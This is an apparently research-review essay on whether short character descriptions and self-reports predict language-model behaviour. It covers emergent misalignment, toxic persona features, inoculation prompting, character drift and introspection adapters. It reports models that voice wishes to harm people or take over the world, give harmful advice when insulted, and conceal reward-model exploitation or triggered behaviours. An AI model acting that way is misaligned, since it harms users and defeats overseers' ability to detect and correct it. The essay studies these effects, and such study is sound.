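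Some inconsistent choices have more structure than random ones. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*) asked seven open models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Noise around a single ranking could not explain the number and size of such inconsistencies, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

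They therefore fitted a mixture, in which a model draws one of up to five rankings at random and then chooses by it, with some noise. In most cases the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, and it did clearly better on many of the moral dilemmas. It can also be fairly compact. A ranking of 50 people takes about 214 bits, so five take about 1,070, while the researchers asked each model for at least 9,800 choices. But a mixture doesn't always reflect competing values. It took about three rankings to describe how DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, partly because the model placed Denver third in some rankings and 41st in another.

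The rankings can also be hard to put into words. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, and its main priorities can be stated briefly as protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Gemma 3 12B needed only about two rankings, but the researchers found no simple moral principle that fits either one. One of the two, for example, protects a pregnant woman and sacrifices a child in a stroller.

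## How much of an assistant's behaviour does a short character description predict?

People often describe an assistant as they would a colleague, in a few words such as "helpful, honest and a little cautious". A short description helps predict a person's behaviour because human traits tend to occur together. Someone who hears that a colleague is conscientious can guess that she answers her email and arrives on time. A short description would also help predict a language model's behaviour if the model's traits occurred in the same combinations.

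### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a short character description roughly predicts an assistant's behaviour. Language models first learn to predict text, a phase called pretraining. In one of the paper's examples, the text is a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Later training on conversations between a user and an assistant selects one of these personas and refines it.

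On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. If the assistant gives response y to prompt x, then

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character).

Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 99% to a well-meaning programmer and 1% to a malicious one, who is ten times as likely to write code with a hidden security flaw. One flawed program changes the odds from 99:1 to 9.9:1, and a second makes them about even. A third raises the probability of the malicious programmer to 91%. These numbers are invented. Marks and colleagues also think it is too strong to claim that later training only updates such probabilities.

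If the account is roughly right, a short description can predict a lot, because the model and the reader have both learned from human writing which traits go together. "Malicious" takes only 10 bits at the rate used earlier, but it leads a reader to expect bad behaviour in programming, medical advice and politics. The model can also add details that no reader would guess. According to *llms roleplay characters*, Anthropic gave Claude traits such as kindness and curiosity, and the model filled in the rest, including a fondness for *The Godfather* and a job as a philosophy professor in San Francisco.

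### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They *fine-tuned* language models (trained them a little further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and one Qwen model, and that it did not arise when the code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The description "it acts like a malicious programmer" covers both the insecure code and the malicious answers, while "it writes insecure code" accurately describes the training data but does not predict those answers.

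Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts. When one prompt asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

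Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment. A reward conveys far less about how to behave than a written answer does. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder that split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then tested each by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the model's activations. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.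 Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes 21 bits, about the length of two words. Much of what the fine-tuning did can therefore be described very briefly to someone who already has the list of features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

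But "it acts like a villain" leaves out which kinds of misbehaviour a model is prone to. Each of Wang and colleagues' datasets produced a different mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong advice.

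The habit of writing insecure code also seems partly separate from the character. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Such a quick recovery makes sense if training was switching the model between characters it could already simulate. But the model still wrote insecure code more often than one that had recovered by training on secure code.

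### Directions for traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) generalised this approach with *persona vectors*. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

Adding αv to the activations strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the method can extract a vector automatically from just an ordinary-language description of the trait. Words like "evil" and "sycophantic" therefore pick out something inside the model that affects its behaviour. Marks and colleagues add that prompts and fine-tuning both change a model's traits through the same vectors.

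These directions mostly form before the model is trained as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. But later training also matters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that was trained on text about a desired character from the start. At the end of pretraining, it scored 52.1% on a test of that character's values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after training as an assistant.

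Persona vectors are weaker evidence that character words cover *all* of a model's dispositions. The method starts from a word a researcher chose, so it can't find a trait that nobody has thought to name.

### One sentence in the training data

*Inoculation prompting* tests more directly whether a sentence captures what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to use both Spanish and capitals, and did so on other subjects too. They then repeated the training with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the sentence for testing. This time the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

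This happens because the training loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the training response. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the sentence and 95% with it, the sentence cuts the bits needed to record that word from 6.6 to 0.07. Training raises the word's score in proportion to 1 − P, which the sentence reduces from 0.99 to 0.05. The model therefore has little left to learn if the sentence captures the lesson, but still has to learn all of it if the sentence misses it. The remaining bits are the L(behaviour given the description) from the earlier calculation of description length, except that here the model interprets the description.

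"You are a malicious, evil assistant" does well on this test. It almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, and it also worked for two other datasets. One consisted of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes aren't malicious, so a person reading the examples would probably not have summarised them with that sentence.

The prompt's meaning matters. A prompt explaining that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

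The persona account attributes this to what each example reveals about the assistant. In the invented calculation above, a malicious programmer was ten times as likely as an obliging one to write a flawed program. If the prompt asks for flawed code, an obliging programmer will write it too, so the ratio is close to one and the odds that the assistant is malicious barely change.

No single sentence accounted for all of the models' behaviour, though. Models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt still wrote insecure code without it, so the prompt explained the broad change in character but not the narrow habit. Small differences in wording also had effects that few people would predict. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only being evil, and some later prompts about writing code could still bring out the misalignment.

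How much a sentence captures also depends on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to answer in Spanish when given the prompt "You are Bob". The prompt then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but it would not have had this effect on a model without that training. They linked "You are Alice" to capital letters in the same way, but that prompt worked less well.

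A separate paper of the same name, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, showed that a candidate sentence can be checked before training. The more strongly a prompt brings out a trait in the original model, the less of that trait the model shows after training with that prompt. When a grader rewarded playful, brief answers, asking for brevity during training produced a model that was nearly as playful as before but hardly brief. If one prompt fails, another might still work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to elicit it, possibly because the model refused. The most effective of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

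### Odd traits in familiar characters

Training can also give a character a trait it doesn't normally have. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, someone insults a helpful adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Models trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

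"It is helpful and harmless" would describe this assistant accurately unless somebody insulted it. Adding "but if insulted, it sometimes gives subtly harmful advice" takes nine words, or 90 bits. If a reader takes "sometimes" to mean 16% of the time, and would otherwise have expected harmful advice 0.9% of the time, the addition saves 0.46 bits per rude conversation. It therefore saves more bits than it uses after about 190 such conversations, though for safety it would be worth including much sooner.

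The assistant took on habits mainly from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters talked about bees after hearing the word "don't", and dismissive characters talked about crows, the assistant learned to talk about bees. It also learned more from characters with ties to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters with ties to less famous universities. *Story Imprinting* suggests that these results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AI characters. The conflict seems modest, since Marks and colleagues already expect the assistant to draw on human characters. The habit of talking about bees is a bigger problem for short descriptions, because nothing in the ordinary idea of a helpful person suggests it.

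### Staying in character

A character description also has to hold for a whole conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the default assistant's activations with those of many other characters the same models could play. The characters differed mainly along one axis, which is roughly how much they resembled the assistant. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can move a model away from the assistant's end of this axis, and that it then behaves less like an assistant.

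*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations for such drift in long programming sessions. Some drifted almost immediately and others after dozens of steps, while one hardly changed. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted how far it would drift. Condensing earlier parts of a session to save space, as programming agents often do, did not reliably reset the character.

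One explanation is that the character was never fully defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the writer nostalgebraist's argument that "the assistant" is an underspecified fictional character, which models fill in with whatever patterns they learned in training. Some developers try to make the character more stable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used reinforcement learning to reward its Beam model for keeping its identity when users tried to change it.

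The persona selection model allows the assistant's character to drift, because it describes the assistant as a range of possible characters that each conversation narrows down. But the more the character depends on the conversation, the longer an accurate description has to be.

### One specification, different models

Developers need specifications that run to tens of thousands of words, so a few trait words must not be enough to fix a character. Marks and colleagues suggest that one reason is that developers want some traits that are rare in human writing, such as comfort with being switched off or with working alongside many copies of oneself. Familiar words don't call up a character with those traits, so developers have to describe it at length.

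Even a long description leaves much of an assistant's behaviour unspecified. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* used pairs of values from a list of 3,307 to generate more than 410,000 requests in which the two values conflicted. Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

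Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow the Model Spec. All five complied with it on 76.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 17.9% of requests where the five differed strongly. Sometimes very different answers all complied. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Someone who knew the Model Spec well could have predicted the refusal, but not which models would suggest alternatives.

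Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also disagreed about what the document requires when each received the whole text and judged 5,000 answers. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of the answers, compared with about 52% expected by chance. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting outline because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate.

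These disagreements limit how accurate the judges can be. When two judges disagree about whether an answer complies, one of them must be wrong, assuming there is a correct verdict. Disagreement on 28% of cases therefore means an average error rate of at least 14%, even though the judges had the full text. The requests were deliberately difficult, so readers would probably do better on everyday ones. But predicting an answer should be harder than judging it, since many different answers can comply.

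The study also found that Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini tended to put emotional depth first, and the OpenAI models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. Short descriptions like these distinguish one developer's models from another's. But for other values, including social equity and personal growth, the models' priorities differed less clearly by developer.

A specification can describe other companies' models better than those of the company that wrote it. *BMMS* compared models on the Model Spec's hard constraints and found that GPT-4o violated 41.5% and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, while two models with no connection to the document violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

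### What a character might leave out

In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that personas explain everything. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In that case, even a complete description of the character would miss the goals that matter most.

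Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play two characters, one whose knowledge extends to 2025 and one whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. Neither character would lie, so the description "it is honest" would be true of both, but the assistant as a whole would still deceive its users.

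In one experiment, the assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in its voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin. Heads means the assistant will be asked an easy probability question, and tails means it will be asked to help poison a city's water supply. When asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the same model gave the two outcomes about equal probability in most versions of the test. The change could be because the assistant's traits spread to everything the model writes, or because the model acquired preferences of its own.

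A short character description also does little to predict an assistant's mistakes. Some models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to a model's limited ability to portray the character, much as an ill-informed novelist might give a scientist the wrong boiling point of water. They may well be right, but then a description of the character can predict what an assistant attempts without predicting whether it succeeds.

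### Does more reinforcement learning weaken the account?

Programs that learned Go and chess purely by reinforcement learning developed goal-directed behaviour without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give language models more opportunity to do the same. But training may more easily adapt a model's existing ability to simulate people pursuing goals than create a new one. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the account did not become less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. Critics reply that capable models already depend much less on the exact wording of a request than earlier ones did, which suggests that they are moving away from imitating text. Later checkpoints of o3 sided with the grader increasingly often, which also fits the critics' view, although a model could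 in principle play a character who cares about grades.

Newer experiments give mixed evidence. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding a few named traits, such as truthfulness, improved a model's behaviour on a broad range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model behaved better in subjects that the training had not covered and was harder to push into a bad character. One would expect this if a few trait words select a whole character. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

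Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards while it answered questions, mostly about itself. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order. One run produced a party loyalist, another a lover of the universe, and a third a self-described Guardian Angel of China. Most of the results were fairly consistent across questions, so a phrase could describe each of them afterwards, but nobody could have predicted which one a run would produce. Some runs stopped producing anything like a character. One ended in strings of hyphenated words, and another in praise for its own "full Band 10/10" draft. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a model this small may be a poor guide to larger ones.

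Reinforcement learning may also change which traits go together. Traits appear together in human writing because they occur together in people. Reinforcement learning can also link traits that merely accompany reward, as in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and the case of ChatGPT's goblins. Knowledge of people helps little in guessing these combinations.

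## Can a model describe its own learned dispositions?

When training combines traits that rarely occur together in people, researchers may not know what to look for. Many of the methods described so far, such as persona vectors, need a candidate description. Researchers don't need one to ask a language model whether anything about how it responds is unusual. If the model has usable information about its own dispositions, its answer could describe one that no researcher had named. But the model could also give a plausible answer without that information.

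### Asking a model about its training

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed one. The examples always showed the risky option being chosen but never labelled it as risky. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report in *Self-Interpretability* that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking with significant accuracy, although the conversation contained no hints about their training.

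Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with other models. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model fine-tuned on risky choices answered accurately every time, and one fine-tuned on insecure code did so 82% of the time. Another model had learned to get a user to say a secret word without the user noticing the manipulation. When asked which word it wanted the user to say, it answered accurately 72% of the time if the word was "ring" and 68% if it was "spring". Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to having a model report a goal, though some of the questions gave hints, such as a list of ten words that included the right one.

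*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on risky or safe choices had much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its activations. For a model fine-tuned to make safe choices, the words closest to this vector included "cautious", terms for "reduce" in several languages, and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represented concepts like caution and used them in many tasks. Pushing its activations towards caution would therefore change both its choices and what it wrote about itself, so its self-description would be accurate even if it never examined its own choices.

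This explanation fits a failure in the same study. The researchers fine-tuned a model to take risks only when a certain trigger was present. The model did this almost perfectly on new examples but answered poorly when asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results with their models. If shard theory is right, many learned dispositions depend on context in this way, and a model might report "I am cautious" without stating the conditions a reader would need to predict its choices.

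### Stating preferences as numbers

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise than a broad tendency. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, was choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight ω between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total

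ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅,

where each a is the option's value on one attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They estimated the weights that the models had actually learned by having them make new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

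The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 characters who had not appeared in any fine-tuning, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. The table shows the correlations between stated and actual weights.

| Decisions | Extra training in reporting? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
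|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with random weights | No | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Characters with random weights | Yes | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters | No | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters | Yes | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation that anyone has found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

A rough calculation converts these correlations into fidelity. If the model always follows its actual weights, and the differences between options are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the stated weights predict about 1 − arccos(r)/π of its choices, where r is the correlation. For GPT-4o this is 68% before the extra training and 77% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. If stating five weights takes 20 words, or 200 bits, the statement starts to shorten the record of the model's choices after about 2,000 choices without the extra training and about 940 with it.

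### Does the model read its disposition or infer it?

Because the weights were random, common sense is unlikely to explain the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports. Most people prefer larger condos, but Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. When Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights that the fine-tuned models had learned. The fine-tuned models also couldn't work out the weights from their earlier choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

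These controls don't establish that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues leave open the possibility that learning the preferences also taught the models to give matching reports. The results for the new characters are harder to interpret, because common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports.

A different control compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions after the researchers changed the models' behaviour. A model might do this by working out its response internally and then reporting a property of it, which wouldn't require knowing why it responds that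 way.

*Strangers to Themselves* applied a similar control to dispositions that experimenters had not deliberately added, and the advantage disappeared. The paper tested 12 models on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many academic subjects. When a model had only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the other models' predictions about themselves correlated better with the model's behaviour, at 0.35. When the model saw records of its own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a different model reading the same records.

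The models described themselves differently from AI agents in general, but mostly in a more flattering way. They estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Fine-tuning a model on its own record helped it predict its behaviour in similar cases, but also changed that behaviour, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

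*Strangers to Themselves* suggests why these results differ from Binder's. A model computes its response to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training can connect a report to that computation. But no single computation contains how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of situations. A learned objective is usually also a disposition across many situations, so success at predicting single responses is weak evidence that a model can describe its objective.

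### When stated preferences fail to predict choices

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people express when asked, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured the gap between the two in medical decisions. Given a patient's details, a model estimated the probability p of a disease. Separately, it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The expected cost is (1 − p)c_FP for diagnosing, p·c_FN for ruling out and c_defer for deferring, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of missing the disease.

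Suppose the probability of disease, p, is 20% and deferring is as bad as a false alarm. A model that treats a missed disease as ten times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose the disease, while one that treats it as three times as bad should rule it out. The researchers asked each model how bad each outcome is, and also inferred this from its decisions. The table shows how many decisions the stated and inferred values each matched.

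| Model | Stated costs | Costs stated for the particular case | Costs inferred from decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The inferred costs had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. Still, the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched less than a third of its decisions, which is worse than random guessing among the three options would do. Every model overstated how much worse it treated a missed disease than a false alarm.

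Questionnaires have similar problems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing too often and adding disclaimers, because human personality tests might use the wrong concepts for AI. Each model answered consistently, but the correlation between the models' answers and people's ratings of their behaviour averaged 0.09 across five broad traits. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but this estimate was uncertain. For caution it was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious.

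The size of the gap between models' stated values and their choices depends partly on how researchers ask. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer neutrally when stating their values made those values agree much better with their forced choices in concrete scenarios, probably because it removed weak preferences. Letting them answer neutrally in the scenarios reduced that agreement, because many models then kept answering "depends" or "equal preference".

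Some self-reports do predict behaviour. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for tasks, and in separate sessions they tended to choose and carry out the tasks they had rated higher. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them broadly misaligned, and as less harmful after retraining. Self-reports may be more accurate about a large shift towards a familiar concept, such as harmfulness, than about smaller differences between ordinary assistants.

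### Training models to report what they learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to report their own behaviours better. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy state its behaviour when asked. Finally, they attached the adapter to models whose behaviours were not in its training set.

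One test used 56 models with hidden behaviours that their developers had trained them not to disclose. An AI investigator using the adapter identified a model's behaviour within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool and 44% using the best tool that examined the models' internals.

The results for another model are more relevant to compact descriptions. Its developers had trained it to exploit reward models' biases through 52 particular habits, and to conceal this aim. It reported 16 of the habits with the adapter, including one it had not learned directly, and 2 without it. But it never reported the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Describing all 52 habits at 20 words each would take 10,400 bits, while "it exploits reward models' biases" takes 50 and could help a reader who knew about such biases predict further habits. The adapter may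 have missed the general aim because it had learned to report one behaviour per model.

When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original model, it also often reported behaviours from its own training set that the model didn't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) reduced this problem in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* by training a separate adapter for each model they examined. Their method compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, and trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. Across eight models, at least one of five answers to a question was correct 66% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the earlier adapter. The share of answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

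Because this method uses the fine-tuning data, the adapter might just be summarising it. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński examined a model at several stages as it learned to switch to French after a trigger. At most 8% of reports were correct early on, when the model rarely switched, but more than 50% were correct once it switched reliably. Some reports also went beyond the data. A model fine-tuned only on false answers to trivia questions reported that it tends to "say things that are not true", which was also correct on other subjects. An AI judge probably overcounted such general reports, since independent raters accepted only about 30% of those it had identified.

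### Dispositions without a name

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose a disposition in advance, such as risk-taking or tidal pools, created training examples to match, and then checked whether the model's answer matched their own description. Success shows that a model can sometimes describe a disposition that people have already described, but it is weak evidence about dispositions that nobody has named. If fine-tuning produces accurate reports by pushing a model towards a concept it already has, as Wang and colleagues suggest, reports are most likely to fail for these unnamed dispositions. The scoring also favours the expected disposition, because a judge with a target description would count an accurate report of a different one as false.

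The random weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study are a partial exception, since no common word describes a preference for small condos with high ceilings. But the researchers named the five attributes in their questions, so the models only had to supply numbers.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied another disposition with no short name: avoiding garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, which form no obvious category. Fine-tuning a small Llama model to write recipes without them raised the share of ingredient lists that avoided all five from 4% to about 90%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named on average only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before the training. Its predictions of which ingredients it would use in a particular dish still matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4%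 for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient.

The model could therefore describe its behaviour one dish at a time, but it couldn't give the short list that would have covered every dish. This may not show a lack of self-knowledge, because the fine-tuning had also made the model less likely to mention the five ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use, so it may have learned to avoid the words themselves. Its answers about what it would put in a dish may also be further instances of the behaviour rather than reports about it.

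Researchers could test self-reports without first naming the disposition by measuring how much a model's answers improve predictions of its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* did this with numerical predictions, using the average behaviour of other models as the baseline. Models' direct self-reports added nothing detectable to that baseline. The predictions they made after seeing the exact test questions added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12. None of these studies tried the same test with open-ended descriptions, which a model would have to use to report a disposition that has no name.

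## Can a network's internal states be translated into words?

A language model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read another network's descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. If the same is true of objectives, translating activations into words might reveal an objective that a model doesn't report.

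An activation is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a network computes at one layer for one token. Researchers have tried to split this list into named parts. They have also trained language models to describe the whole list in prose.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Superposition makes a network's parts hard to name. A network with two neurons, each holding one number, can represent five concepts by giving each concept its own combination of values. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition with a similar example and describes a toy model with 400 features and 30 neurons.

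| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pianos | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Taxes | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Rain | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Soup | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later layer can check for pianos by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in the pianos row and adding the results. If the text is only about dogs, this sum is 1 using the dogs row, 0.31 using the pianos or soup row, and −0.81 using the taxes or rain row, so a cutoff of 0.5 picks out dogs. If the text is about dogs and taxes, adding their rows gives neuron values of 0.19 and 0.59. The sum is then 0.62 for pianos but only 0.19 for dogs and for taxes, so the network detects pianos and misses both real subjects. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also leaves neuron 1 without a simple label, because dogs, pianos and soup all raise its value.

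A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rebuilding each activation x from a much longer list of features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, like a row of the table, and each f is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation (0.31, 0.95) from pianos at a strength of 1, or from dogs and taxes at a strength of 1.62 each. The penalty favours pianos. It also favours pianos when the text really is about dogs and taxes, so a sparse autoencoder can make the same mistake as the network.

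To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. The names can cover only what the autoencoder reconstructs. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with reconstructions from the autoencoders of that time usually made a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

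A direction may also lack a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a vector that steered a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, so directions that arise in ordinary training may have more consistent meanings. Still, a label based on a feature's strongest activations could be wrong about its weaker ones.

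### A long dictionary

Even perfect labels would not be a compact description. The sparse autoencoder in which Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" has 2.1 million features. At 10 bits a word, ten-word labels for all of them would take 210 million bits, 600 times the length of Claude's constitution. The labels would give a reader words to describe what the network computes, but to predict its behaviour, the reader would also need to know which features are active in each situation and how they affect one another.

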